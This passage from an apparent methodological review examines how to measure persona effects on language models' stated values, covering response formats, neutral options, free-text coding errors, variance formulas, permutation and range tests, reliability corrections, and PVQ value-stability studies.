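For the larger models, writing freely improved agreement by only 0.02 over choosing from the list. Reading the first word's probabilities was far worse. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used that method to measure the bias towards "A", so part of what they found may come from the method. The 0.76 may not hold for value questions, because the American descriptions included the person's party, which is enough to predict many votes. Some of the remaining disagreement may also arise when the model sorts its own text into a list, which again has an order.

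### Adding "no preference"

A smaller change is to keep the scale and add a neutral point. Khan and colleagues did this to test Mazeika and colleagues' claim, based on forced choices, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. For every pair of 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from the other, in both orders and three times each. They used a four-point scale, from "strongly prefer" the first option to "strongly prefer" the second, and a five-point scale that added "No preference" in the middle.

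GPT-4o ranked the countries on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced format produced the ranking, and they caution against reading a deep bias into it.

The two results can both be accurate. Someone with no real preference between two brands of bottled water may still pick the same one most days if told to choose. A weak but consistent leaning like this would show up on the four-point scale but not on the five-point one, where it is too weak to count as "somewhat prefer". Because Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, the ranking is unlikely to be a simple order effect.

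GPT-4o may also give neutral answers because developers train models to avoid ranking human lives, which makes "No preference" the safe reply. More unequal pairs would help to test this. If GPT-4o still reported no preference between saving one life and saving a thousand, it would be using the middle option to decline, and its neutral answers about countries would be weak evidence that it values lives in them equally.

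### Same question or a different one

Whether results like these belong in the noise floor depends on whether the question is still the same in the new format. Reversing the options keeps the question the same. A respondent who prefers the bus line over the library prefers it wherever it appears in the list, so any change in the answer is measurement error. Adding a neutral option changes the question, because a respondent with no preference can now say so, but has to misreport it on a forced-choice scale. A difference between the answers on these two scales is not measurement error, because the forced-choice scale measures which way the model leans when it has to choose, while the other measures whether it would claim a preference at all.

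One way to tell a format change from a change to the question is to write down, before running the experiment, which answer on the new form matches each answer on the old one for a respondent whose view has not changed. If every answer has exactly one counterpart, the edit is a format change and all disagreement between the forms counts toward the noise floor. If some answer has no counterpart, or more than one, the edit has changed the question for at least some respondents.

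A researcher can check this list by experiment, since a prompt can state a view for the model to hold. The researcher could tell the model that it thinks a life counts the same in every country, then ask it to answer on both of Khan and colleagues' scales. Only the five-point scale has an accurate answer for that view. The researcher could then tell the model that it slightly favours the first option, and see whether it answers "somewhat prefer" on both scales. This check only shows whether a format can express a view. It would be a bad way to estimate the size of the noise, because a model probably sticks to a view in its instructions more firmly than to its own leanings.

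Applied to the experiments above, the test gives this:

| Change | Counterpart for a fixed view? | What to do with a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Options reversed, or opening question paraphrased | Yes | Add it to the noise floor |
| Free text, with an order to take a side | Yes, for the side taken | Add reversals to the noise floor, after allowing for coding error |
| Free text, with no such order | Only for replies that take a side | Add reversals; report silence separately |
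| Neutral option added | Not for weak or absent preferences | Report it as a finding |
| Proposition itself altered | No | Treat it as another question |

A model can have one weak, steady lean if it agrees with a proposition when it must choose and stays neutral when it may, but not if it agrees in one format and disagrees in another. The 19 and 23 reversals that Röttger and colleagues found therefore belong in the noise floor, because both formats required a choice. GPT-4's failure to give any valid answer does not belong there, because it isn't a reversal.

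In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) make a similar separation statistically. They first model how likely a language model is to avoid a political item, then estimate its leaning from the items it answers. They also warn that a middle option such as "maybe" is ambiguous and differs from permission not to answer. A study that offers only a middle option or only permission not to answer may therefore mix indifference with avoidance.

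The last row of the table matters because Kabir and colleagues changed the content of their questions along with the format. In the standard version, they ask how justifiable abortion is from 1 to 10, while in the free-text version they ask for an opinion on "Abortion is always justifiable." Someone who would answer 7 to the first should disagree with the second. The workplace questions change even more. In the closed version, they ask the German persona how important pleasant colleagues are, and in the free-text version they ask whether pleasant colleagues are of utmost importance to "the Germans". Differences between those answers can't count as format noise or as evidence that free text reveals truer values.

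The format a persona study needs depends on its claim. A forced choice, presented in both orders, is enough to show that a persona changes what the model picks when it has to pick. A study claiming that the persona makes the model value some lives above others should include a neutral option, because a character with such values could still state them when neutrality is allowed. Adding this option need not shrink the measured effect. If a villain persona "strongly prefers" one country's lives and the default assistant has no preference, a forced scale might understate the change. When the concern is what a model writes for its users, the study should measure free text directly. *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* measures cultural values in open-ended writing.

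### Errors in coding free text

Free-text replies avoid the biases of a list of options, but they have to be interpreted. Wright and colleagues used a small Mistral model to code the replies, and it matched the majority verdict of human readers on 87% of test replies. Agreement among the readers was only moderate to substantial.

A coding error rate of 13% can inflate the noise floor for single items while hiding part of a persona's overall effect. Suppose a model's stance never changes between two free-text conditions, and the coder's mistakes are independent. Both codes will be right on about 76% of items, and the two will differ on roughly 23%, all of them false reversals. If the coder confuses "agree" with "disagree" equally often in both directions, every difference in the share agreeing is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.13, or 0.74, so a real persona effect of 20 points appears as about 15.

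A few coding errors can inflate the count of contradictory propositions, because one miscoded reply can make unanimous answers look split. Röttger and colleagues' coder was right on 99 of 100 hand-checked replies from Mistral. Mistral wrote 620 free-text replies, ten for each proposition, so at that rate about six would be miscoded. In the worst case, each error would fall on a different proposition whose replies actually agreed, and six of the ten propositions with contradictory free-text answers would be artefacts. The error rate is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 100 replies.

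Errors also cluster where values are most contested. Kabir and colleagues' human and machine coders diverged mainly on God, homosexuality and abortion, where the human readers often struggled to turn a hedged paragraph into a number from 1 to 10 and the model assigned one readily. Independent errors average out over many items, but these errors may depend on the persona, which can change the style of the text as well as its stance. A coder that reads the default assistant's balanced paragraphs well may misread a sarcastic villain, and the resulting difference between the persona and its baseline would look like a persona effect. Researchers who use free text should therefore have people check a sample of replies from every persona, including the default assistant.

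## How large a persona effect must be: the statistics

To judge a persona effect in any response format, a researcher needs to know how much the effect would vary across equally good wordings.

### The variance of a persona effect

Suppose a researcher puts F wordings of a question to both the persona and the default assistant, R times each, and codes every answer on a scale from 0 to 1. "Wording" here covers any format change that leaves the question the same, including option order. Each answer has four parts: the respondent's average over all wordings, a shift that the wording gives to both respondents, a shift that it gives to only one of them, and random variation from one run to the next. Subtracting the default assistant's answers from the persona's cancels the shared shift. The other sources of error remain, and the variance of the average difference is

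σ²_int/F + 2σ²_e/(FR)

Here σ_int, the persona-by-wording interaction, is the standard deviation of the persona's true effect across wordings. The sampling spread, σ_e, is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same prompt, and the 2 appears because both respondents' answers vary in this way. The square root of the expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured effect and the true one.

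R appears only in the second term, so repeating one wording never shrinks the interaction. Take a true effect of 0.12, with σ_int at 0.10 and σ_e at 0.30, and a budget of 200 answers from each respondent:

| Wordings | Answers per wording | Interaction term | Sampling term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0100 | 0.0009 | 0.104 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.037 |
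| 200 | 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 0.031 |

With one wording, the effect is only slightly larger than its standard error of 0.104, so it could easily be due to the phrasing. A researcher who looks only at the spread of the 200 answers would calculate a standard error of 0.03, which puts the effect four standard errors from zero and makes it look decisive. Collecting 10,000 answers instead of 200 would lower the true standard error only to 0.100.

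With twenty wordings of ten answers each, the effect is more than three standard errors from zero. The sampling term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of answers, so for a fixed total, more wordings are always better. But somebody has to write the wordings and check that they mean the same thing, and going from 20 to 200 gains little.

The researcher can estimate the standard error without knowing σ_int or σ_e in advance, by computing the persona's effect separately for each wording, taking the standard deviation of those effects and dividing by √F. In the twenty-wording design, the standard deviation would be about 0.167, and dividing by √20 gives 0.037 again. With only one wording, the researcher cannot compute this standard deviation and so cannot estimate the study's largest source of error.

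Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for the related mistake of treating the particular stimuli in an experiment as if no others could have been used. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to studies that treat one generated text as typical of a prompt, and warns that ignoring the variation between texts inflates the estimated effect. Studies make the same mistake when they treat one wording as typical of a question.

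The usual remedy in psychology is a mixed model, a regression that treats the questions as a random sample. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a short program for one. The basic version lets the average answer vary between questions but holds the effect of the experimental condition constant. The paper advises letting that effect vary too when each question appears under more than one condition, as it always does in a persona study. σ_int is the variation that the basic version leaves out. With five wordings, the basic version would put the standard error near 0.03 when it is really 0.054.

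### When wording matters less

How much of the error comes from wording depends on the task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied models that rate texts for safety or political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out variation from choices such as the prompt's wording and the model doing the rating. Adding more texts made the usual confidence intervals less trustworthy, because they narrowed around a value that still depended on those choices.

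In the safety ratings, however, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of rating model accounted for 43.8% and the interaction between the two for another 12.4%. A wording can therefore have almost no average effect and still affect raters differently, and this kind of variation remains when personas are compared. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, all the terms involving wording together accounted for only 2.7%. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest source of error before spending the main budget. This seems right for persona studies too, especially where another model codes the free text.

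More repeats do help when random sampling is the larger source of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that random variation between answers usually contributed more error than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points for an ordinary statistical test to detect the difference. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging many answers to each question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

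The worked example is similar once it has twenty wordings, because the sampling term is then larger than the interaction term. Doubling the repeats would cut the standard error from 0.037 to 0.031, while using those extra answers for twenty more wordings would cut it to 0.026.

An instruction such as "Choose the option closest to your view" precedes every item in a questionnaire, so a hundred items under it still test only one wording of the instruction. Adding more items will not average out any unusual reaction the persona has to that wording. Rewording each item separately is less of a problem, because the persona's odd reactions to particular items partly cancel out.

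### Sneakers against sneakers

Helm and Priebe work on a neighbouring problem, which of two messages a population of simulated shoppers prefers. In their model, each shopper has a basic inclination to say yes, and each wording shifts it. They put the shifts on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of yes to no, so that shifts can add up without pushing a probability past 0 or 1. For shopper i and wording j of message A,

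log-odds of yes = b_i + u_j + ε_ij

where b_i is the shopper's inclination, u_j is a shift that the wording gives to every shopper, and ε_ij is a shift that it gives to this shopper alone. Message B has the same expression plus β, the average preference for B. A further parameter, ρ, is the share of the wording variance that all shoppers have in common.

Estimates of ρ for nine Mistral and Qwen models ranged from 0.09 to 0.48, so more than half of the wording variance was specific to a shopper. This is a problem for persona studies because the shopper-specific part does not cancel when a researcher subtracts one respondent from another. That part is probably overestimated, because Helm and Priebe had 20 answers for each shopper and wording and did not subtract the sampling noise, which therefore counts as shopper-specific. Some of the paraphrases also change the product, for example from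 "running shoes" to "stylish sneakers", and a shopper could reasonably respond to those differently.

To see how often a standard test finds a preference that does not exist, the researchers split 50 wordings about sneakers in half and treated the halves as rival messages. A test at the 5% level should report a preference in about 5% of such trials. They used the sign test, which counts how many shoppers said yes more often to each message and checks whether the split is more uneven than coin tosses would produce. With 50 shoppers, it reported a false preference in 31% to 72% of trials, excluding one small model that always said yes. (The paper's introduction mentions rates above 80%, but the highest rate in the results for individual models is 72%.) With 10 shoppers, the rate was never above 32%. Adding shoppers made the test worse because they all read the same sentences, so their verdicts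 were not independent.

The published explanation is not quite right, however. In the model as printed, both messages have the same u_j and ε_ij. If there is no preference, β is zero, so each shopper is as likely to say yes to A as to B under every wording. Any difference between the answers to the two messages then comes only from random sampling, which is independent for each shopper, so the sign test should be valid once ties are set aside. The paper's proof that the test fails starts from the correlation between shoppers' answers, but subtracting the answers to B from the answers to A removes that correlation.

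The error rate in the data was inflated because the two halves contained different sentences. If one half happened to have the more appealing phrasings, all the shoppers leaned towards it. Estimates for the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model suggest that, with five wordings per message, the chance split of sentences between the halves typically shifts every shopper's log-odds by about 0.67, enough to raise the probability of saying yes from 50% to 66%.

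A persona study makes this error if it compares the persona's answers with a figure for the default assistant from another paper, which used a different prompt. It can avoid the error by putting the same wordings to both the persona and the default assistant.

### Flipping signs

Helm and Priebe replace the sign test with a permutation test that treats wordings, not shoppers, as the independent pieces of evidence. It works as follows:

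1. For each wording, average the yes answers over all shoppers and repeats, and subtract the average for message B from the average for message A.
2. Average these differences over the wordings.
3. Give each difference a plus or minus sign at random and average again. This imitates swapping the labels A and B, which should make no difference if nobody has a preference.
4. Repeat the random flipping many times. The p-value is the share of flips whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

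On the sneaker data, this test reported a false preference in 1% to 8% of trials.

Suppose a study has six wordings, with differences of 0.20, 0.18, 0.15, 0.14, 0.10 and −0.05, which average 0.12. There are 64 ways to assign signs to the six differences. Only two give an average of 0.12 or more: the observed one, and the one that makes the −0.05 positive as well. Reversing every sign in those two gives averages of −0.12 or less, so the p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625. If all six differences had been positive, it would have been 2/64, or about 0.03. With six wordings, a result can be significant at the 5% level only if all six differences have the same sign.

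With five wordings, an exact test cannot find a significant effect at the 0.05 level. There are only 32 arrangements of flips, and at least two are always as extreme as the observed result, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Yet the published results include rejections with five wordings, in as many as 67% of trials for one model. A test that draws the flips at random can produce an estimated p-value under 0.05 by luck, but with a thousand flips this would happen only about 6% of the time even when all five wordings agreed. Luck is therefore a poor explanation unless the number of flips was very small.

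This weakens one of the paper's arguments for adding wordings before repeats. With the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, 50 shoppers and five wordings, raising the repeats from 5 to 20 left the detection rate for a real preference at 49%. Using twenty wordings with 5 repeats raised it to 100%. But the 49% should have been zero, so it is hard to say what it measures. The advice is still sound because it follows from the variance formula.

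### From shoppers to a persona and its default

To adapt the test to a persona, the researcher averages the answers to each wording over both option orders, then subtracts the default assistant's average from the persona's to get one difference per wording. The flipping then proceeds as before. The researcher can also replace the default assistant with a control persona to check that the effect does not come merely from adding text.

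If the persona prompt has no effect at all, its answers and the default assistant's are interchangeable, and the test based on flips is exact. More likely, an irrelevant persona nudges some wordings up and others down, with an average of zero. The test is then exact only if upward and downward nudges of the same size are equally common. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) reviews a general version of the test, in which separate groups of observations take the place of wordings, and lists this symmetry among its conditions, along with independence between the groups. Twenty paraphrases made by swapping synonyms in four sentences are closer to four independent wordings than to twenty, which is too few for the test.

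Testing several personas requires a stricter significance threshold for each one. A common correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so testing two personas requires a p-value of 0.025 or less. Six wordings cannot give a p-value below 0.031, so they are too few for even two personas. Eight wordings can reach 0.008, which is low enough for six personas.

To test a claim about a group, such as conservative personas in general, the researcher first averages over the personas in that group within each wording, then flips the signs. Otherwise the analysis counts 50 persona descriptions tested with one wording as 50 pieces of evidence, which is the same mistake as in the sign test.

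### A null hypothesis that includes rewordings

With enough answers, an ordinary test will find a difference between almost any two prompts. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great. It said yes in 87.0% of 168,700 runs. Writing the name as "R.A. Fisher" raised the figure to 94.8%, and the p-value for the difference was close to zero. (A figure caption gives the second version a slightly different ending as well, so the dots may not be the whole cause.)

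Their solution is to change what the test has to reject. The user lists wordings that count as equivalent, and the null hypothesis is that the new question's share of yes answers lies somewhere in the range that these wordings produce. The test estimates the share p̂_j for each of m equivalent wordings and the share p̂′ for the new question, then takes the distance to the nearest one:

T = min |p̂_j − p̂′|

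The test rejects the null hypothesis if T exceeds a threshold, which depends on the width of the range and on the numbers of wordings and repeats. In one run, the equivalent wordings had an estimated range from 0.898 to 1, and the threshold was 0.085. With this threshold, the test seldom rejected the null hypothesis when only the dots in "R.A." changed, but it readily detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist".

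The same idea can be applied to personas by using the default assistant's answers under many wordings as the range. This test is much more demanding than the sign-flip test. A persona that added five points under every wording would usually stay inside the range, but the sign-flip test would easily detect it. The range test suits claims that a persona shifts answers more than rewording does, while the sign-flip test suits claims that it shifts them consistently.

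The range test is also expensive. The run with the 0.085 threshold used 26 wordings and 192,307 answers to each. The experiment needed at least two million answers to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 10%, and about 20 million prompts in total. That cost only about $200 on a small open model, but few persona studies could afford it on a commercial one. The guarantee also assumes that the shares measured for equivalent wordings are spread evenly over their range, and they were not. For most studies, plotting the persona's answers against the default assistant's range is probably enough, even without the guarantee.

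### Correlations between whole profiles

When a study correlates the persona's utilities with the default assistant's, the cross-format correlations show how high the result could be if nothing but noise separated the two. Suppose the default assistant's utilities correlate at r₁ = 0.90 between two wordings and the persona's at r₂ = 0.80. If the persona and the default assistant had exactly the same underlying utilities, the expected correlation between them would be √(0.90 × 0.80), or about 0.85. An observed 0.80 is hardly below that. The correction for unreliability, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904, divides the observed correlation r by this ceiling:

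corrected correlation = r/√(r₁r₂)

Here an observed 0.80 becomes 0.94, so most of the apparent change was noise. Observed values of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.71 and 0.47, which would still point to a real difference.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two profiles are unrelated, which is easy to violate by accident. If the persona and the default assistant both answer wording 1, any quirk of that wording affects both and makes them look more alike than they are. With the reliabilities above, an inflated correlation of 0.88 would be corrected to 1.04, above the maximum possible value of 1. The researcher should therefore correlate the persona under one wording with the default assistant under the other, repeat this with the wordings swapped, and average the two correlations. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) simulated such shared errors and found that a correlation of 0.3 between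 the errors added 0.15 to the estimate.

The reliabilities used in the correction must also be those of the scores being correlated. If one wording has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K wordings as Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r). A reliability of 0.80 for one wording becomes 0.94 for an average of four. Using 0.80 to correct profiles that already average four wordings would correct for noise that the averaging has already removed.

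When reliabilities are low, the correction can fail badly, because dividing by an uncertain number close to zero can give almost any result. Li and Ni correlated two scores for how hard an image is for a model to learn, separately for 100 classes of images. In 70 of the classes the corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. They propose correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of each one's confidence interval so that the correction is more likely to be too small than too large. Otherwise, they recommend reporting the uncorrected figure and stating that it is uncorrected. In simulations with reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time with 50 units, while with 500 units it more than halved the average squared error. Utility studies with hundreds of outcomes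 are less at risk, provided that their cross-format correlations are reasonably high.

They may not be high for the part of a profile that matters. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing memory between conversations, using five question formats. Three models gave too many unusable answers for the main analysis. For the other five, Hung estimated how reliably the study measured what was distinctive in each model's ranking of the outcomes, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Like the variance formula for personas, the calculation divides an interaction term by the number of formats and a residual term by the number of formats times the number of repeats.

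| Formats | Repeats | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |

Doubling the number of formats improved reliability far more than doubling the number of repeats, and a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats. These figures exaggerate the noise from rewording alone, because the formats differed in more than wording. Asking at what rate the model would trade one outcome for another is arguably a different question from asking which of the two it prefers. Forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the model's predictions of its own choices, but at −0.29 with ratings on a scale whose steps were described in words. Hung notes that a scoring error in that scale could have produced the negative sign.

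A model's distinctive preferences can be this unreliable even when whole profiles correlate well. Nearly every persona will probably prefer a fall in global poverty to a kayak, and many obvious comparisons like this can keep the correlation near 1 even when the persona and the default assistant disagree about everything contested. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*. They measured how answers changed when they changed one attribute of a persona, such as its tolerance for risk, and fitted multipliers for how training had altered each attribute's effect. The multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across different prompt wordings, but these fell to between 0.15 and 0.63 once Zhou and colleagues subtracted the average multiplier.

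An ordinary correlation removes each profile's average but not the ranking that all personas share. A researcher can remove that shared ranking by subtracting the mean profile of a large set of personas, or can report contested outcomes separately. The researcher must then compute the cross-format correlations from the same reduced data, and these will usually be lower too.

### Four standards for a persona effect

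Researchers who say that a persona "changed" a model's values may mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the effect is detectable, meaning that its average over wordings is further from zero than the interaction and random sampling would easily produce. Both the sign-flip test and a confidence interval built from the differences between wordings can check this. In the worked example with twenty wordings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.20. A detectable effect can still be very small, because any steady effect becomes detectable with enough wordings.

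A stronger claim is that the effect has the same sign in every format. Averaging across formats can hide a reversal. When Li and Ni compared two small models on a science exam, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples in the prompt and trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points, which describes neither setting. Li and Ni therefore declare a winner only if the confidence interval excludes zero on the same side in every setting. This rule is somewhat less sensitive than averaging. In simulations where the settings agreed, it reached the right verdict for 89.5% of pairs, compared with nearly 100% for averaging.

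Requiring the same sign from every paraphrase would be a mistake. In the worked example, the true effect varies across wordings around 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so it is negative for about one wording in nine, and twenty wordings would all have the same sign only about 9% of the time. Li and Ni average over wordings and option orders, which are interchangeable, but keep separate the settings that a result would name. In a persona study, those settings would include forced choice and free text. Persona studies should also check how the effect changes when the persona prompt itself is reworded. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) used three versions of a persona prompt about a speaker's language and compared the resulting advice with advice generated in the language itself. The difference kept its direction on 14 of 17 linguistic measures, and the three reversals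 involved differences that were not significant. The sizes changed with the wording, so the study supports claims about direction better than claims about magnitude.

Some researchers instead test whether the effect is larger than the format spread, which is how much format changes move the default assistant. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* made a similar comparison between the range across persona designs and the range across rewordings, and the range test of Acharyya and colleagues is a formal version. An effect can fail this test and still be real. For example, the retired schoolteacher favoured the library by 20 points in both option orders, which is a consistent effect even though it was no larger than the order effect.

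The format spread matters most when the persona and the default assistant answer different wordings, because the shared shifts then do not cancel. If those shifts have a standard deviation of 0.15 and each respondent answers a different single wording, the standard error in the worked example rises from 0.104 to about 0.24. An effect of 0.12 would be undetectable in such a comparison, though a study with matched wordings could establish it.

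Researchers should decide how large an effect must be to matter before they see the data, even though this is not a statistical question. Zhou and colleagues fixed a reference size in advance, reported it separately from significance, and said that nobody had validated it as a threshold of practical importance. Dividing the effect by the spread of the answers, as psychologists often do, is a poor substitute for this decision. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that models often vary less than people, which inflates such ratios, and at temperature zero the spread of repeated answers can fall to zero. A difference on the original scale is easier to interpret, particularly beside a human comparison such as the 0.114 difference between countries in Khan and colleagues' polls.

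Suppose the researcher had decided that any effect under 0.05 was negligible. Twenty wordings, which gave an interval from 0.04 to 0.20, would be enough to detect the effect but not quite enough to show that it matters, because the interval includes values below 0.05. Forty wordings with ten answers each would narrow the interval to between about 0.07 and 0.17, which is entirely above the threshold. To support a claim that a persona leaves values unchanged, the whole interval would have to lie between −0.05 and 0.05. A study with one wording could not support either conclusion, because its interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.32.

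## Value questionnaires under unrelated contexts and assigned roles

Text that comes before every item of a questionnaire such as the PVQ-40 can affect all the answers. Several studies have therefore kept the questionnaire fixed and varied the text around it, using either material unrelated to values or a role for the model to play.

### Chess, jazz and C++

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave two value questionnaires to ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5). They used a version of the PVQ, which scores ten personal values, and the Values Survey Module, which scores Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, including individualism and long-term orientation.

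Kovač and colleagues varied the context in three ways. They put the questions after a short chat about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes; they wrote them as a chat message, a configuration file or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX; or they placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on one of six kinds of music before the questions. ChatGPT answered each question separately, always with the most likely option. They repeated every questionnaire 50 times with the options in random orders.

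They then ran an analysis of variance for each value, which tests whether group averages differ by more than the spread within the groups would explain. They set the significance threshold at 0.005 for the ten personal values and 0.0083 for the six cultural dimensions to allow for multiple tests. Chats and text formats significantly changed every score on both questionnaires. The music paragraphs significantly changed all but three scores: power among the personal values, and power distance and masculinity among the cultural dimensions.

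Statistical significance means little here, because the 50 replicates are one model given the answer options in different orders. The model always gives its most likely answer, so the order effect is the main source of variation within a group. In a simple comparison of two contexts, a difference of about 0.57 within-group standard deviations is enough for significance at the 0.005 level. Running more orders would make even smaller differences significant. Six options have only 720 orders, and running them all would give both averages exactly, so any difference would count, however small. Each kind of music is also represented by only one paragraph, so the result for jazz is about that paragraph, not jazz in general.

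The effect sizes have a similar problem. They are given as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within the groups. ChatGPT's score for power differed by a d of 5.86 between the chat and C++ formats, while the largest change in the human studies that Kovač and colleagues collected was 0.53. But the spread in the human studies comes from differences among people, while ChatGPT's comes from changing the order of the answer options, which may produce a much smaller spread.

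Correlating the ten scores in one context with the ten in another avoids this division. The correlation between chat and C++ averaged only 0.05, compared with 0.59 for people who answered at 20 and again at 28. The correlation between any two music paragraphs was at least 0.77. So writing the question as code did disrupt ChatGPT's value profile, and the music paragraphs disrupted it much less.

### Intended and unintended shifts on one scale

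Kovač and colleagues also told models which values to hold, with prompts such as "You are a person attributing extremely more importance to" a named group of values. The PVQ has four such groups. Their measure, which they call controllability, rescales all scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes

C = average score of the targeted values − average score of the other values

and then averages C over the four personas. If the targeted values score 0.9 and the others 0.3, C is 0.6. A persona prompt with no effect would give a C near zero, because the groups that the model already favours and those it doesn't would nearly cancel out.

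In a comparison of 16 models, GPT-3.5 had the highest C on the PVQ, at 0.681, followed by GPT-4 at 0.518. Base models and several small chat models stayed near zero. The best results were lower on the cultural questionnaire (0.265) and on a personality questionnaire (0.400), and no way of giving the persona worked best in every case. The prompts also gave only coarse control over the size of the effect, because GPT-3.5 still reached 0.492 when the persona attributed only "slightly more" importance to the values, almost three-quarters of the effect of "extremely more".

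The published figures allow a rough comparison between these intended effects and the unintended ones. Multiplying d by the spread over option orders turns it back into a difference in scores, and Kovač and colleagues report the variance over orders for each model and type of persona prompt. (The variances appear to be on the same 0-to-1 scale. A model that always picked the same letter would have a variance of about 0.117, and Ada, an early OpenAI model, has 0.114.)

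| Model | Intended gap, C | Average d between text formats | Spread over option orders | Implied format shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.12–0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.07–0.12 |
| Upstage Llama 2 70B | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Upstage Llama 65B | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.14–0.17 |
| OpenAssistant 30B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.22–0.29 | 0.08–0.11 |

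A typical change of format moved a value by roughly a tenth to a quarter of the intended gap for the GPT-3.5 models, and by about half of the gap for OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant looks like the most stable model in the table if judged by d alone, but only because option order affects it so much.

These estimates are probably somewhat too high, since the largest values of d tend to occur where the spread is unusually small. They also use the spread from runs with a persona for runs without one, which could bias them in either direction. The same method gives a shift in power between chat and C++ of 0.49 to 0.68, which would be comparable to the intended gap, but I would not put much weight on a single extreme value.

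The intended effects are also about as large as a persona effect can get, because the prompt names the values that the questionnaire measures. A persona such as a retired schoolteacher would presumably change the scores much less, while the noise would be just as large.

### Do personas keep their places?

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) measured two kinds of value stability in models that play many characters. Rank-order stability is the extent to which personas keep their places relative to each other across contexts, for example whether Gandalf always scores higher on benevolence than Sauron. For each value, they correlated all the personas' scores in one context with their scores in another, then averaged over values and pairs of contexts. Ipsative stability is the extent to which one respondent keeps the same ordering of values, for example whether Gandalf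 always puts benevolence above power. To measure it, they correlated a single respondent's scores on the ten values in one context with the same respondent's scores in another.

A model's ordering of values can be stable within each persona even when the ranking of personas on a given value is not. If a model playing Gandalf and Sauron answered like the default assistant in both roles, each character would have a very stable ordering of values, but which of them scored higher on benevolence would depend on chance.

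Kovač and colleagues tested 21 models from six families. Each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and 50 real people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. The model chatted about one of five topics with a copy of itself playing the user, then answered the PVQ-40. The main comparison of ipsative stability used no persona.

| Respondent | Rank-order, Tolkien characters | Ipsative, no persona |
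|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| People, from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Two versions of GPT-3.5 had rank-order stabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, and the Llama 2 and Phi families scored lower. When assigned the real people as personas, Mixtral reached 0.50 and Qwen-72B 0.46. No model matched human rank-order stability, even though the people were measured years apart and the models only across different chats.

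Personas can still be useful when scores from two single conversations correlate at 0.43. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging scores over five conversations would raise the reliability to 0.79, which is a reason to test each persona in several contexts.

Averaging helps less if the persona fades. Mixtral's rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 35, then levelled off, while its ipsative stability stayed high. Kovač and colleagues found that as the conversation went on, the characters' value profiles moved closer to the one Mixtral gives with no persona and no chat. A questionnaire given straight after the persona prompt may therefore overstate the persona's effect later in the conversation.

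They also checked whether characters who claimed to value benevolence gave more coins to a beggar. The correlation was positive for the more stable models but stayed below 0.3. Mixtral's stability was 0.43 on the questionnaire and 0.31 on the donations, so noise alone would limit the correlation to roughly √(0.43 × 0.31), or 0.37. Most of the apparent gap between stated values and behaviour could therefore be due to noise.

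### Newer models hold a role better

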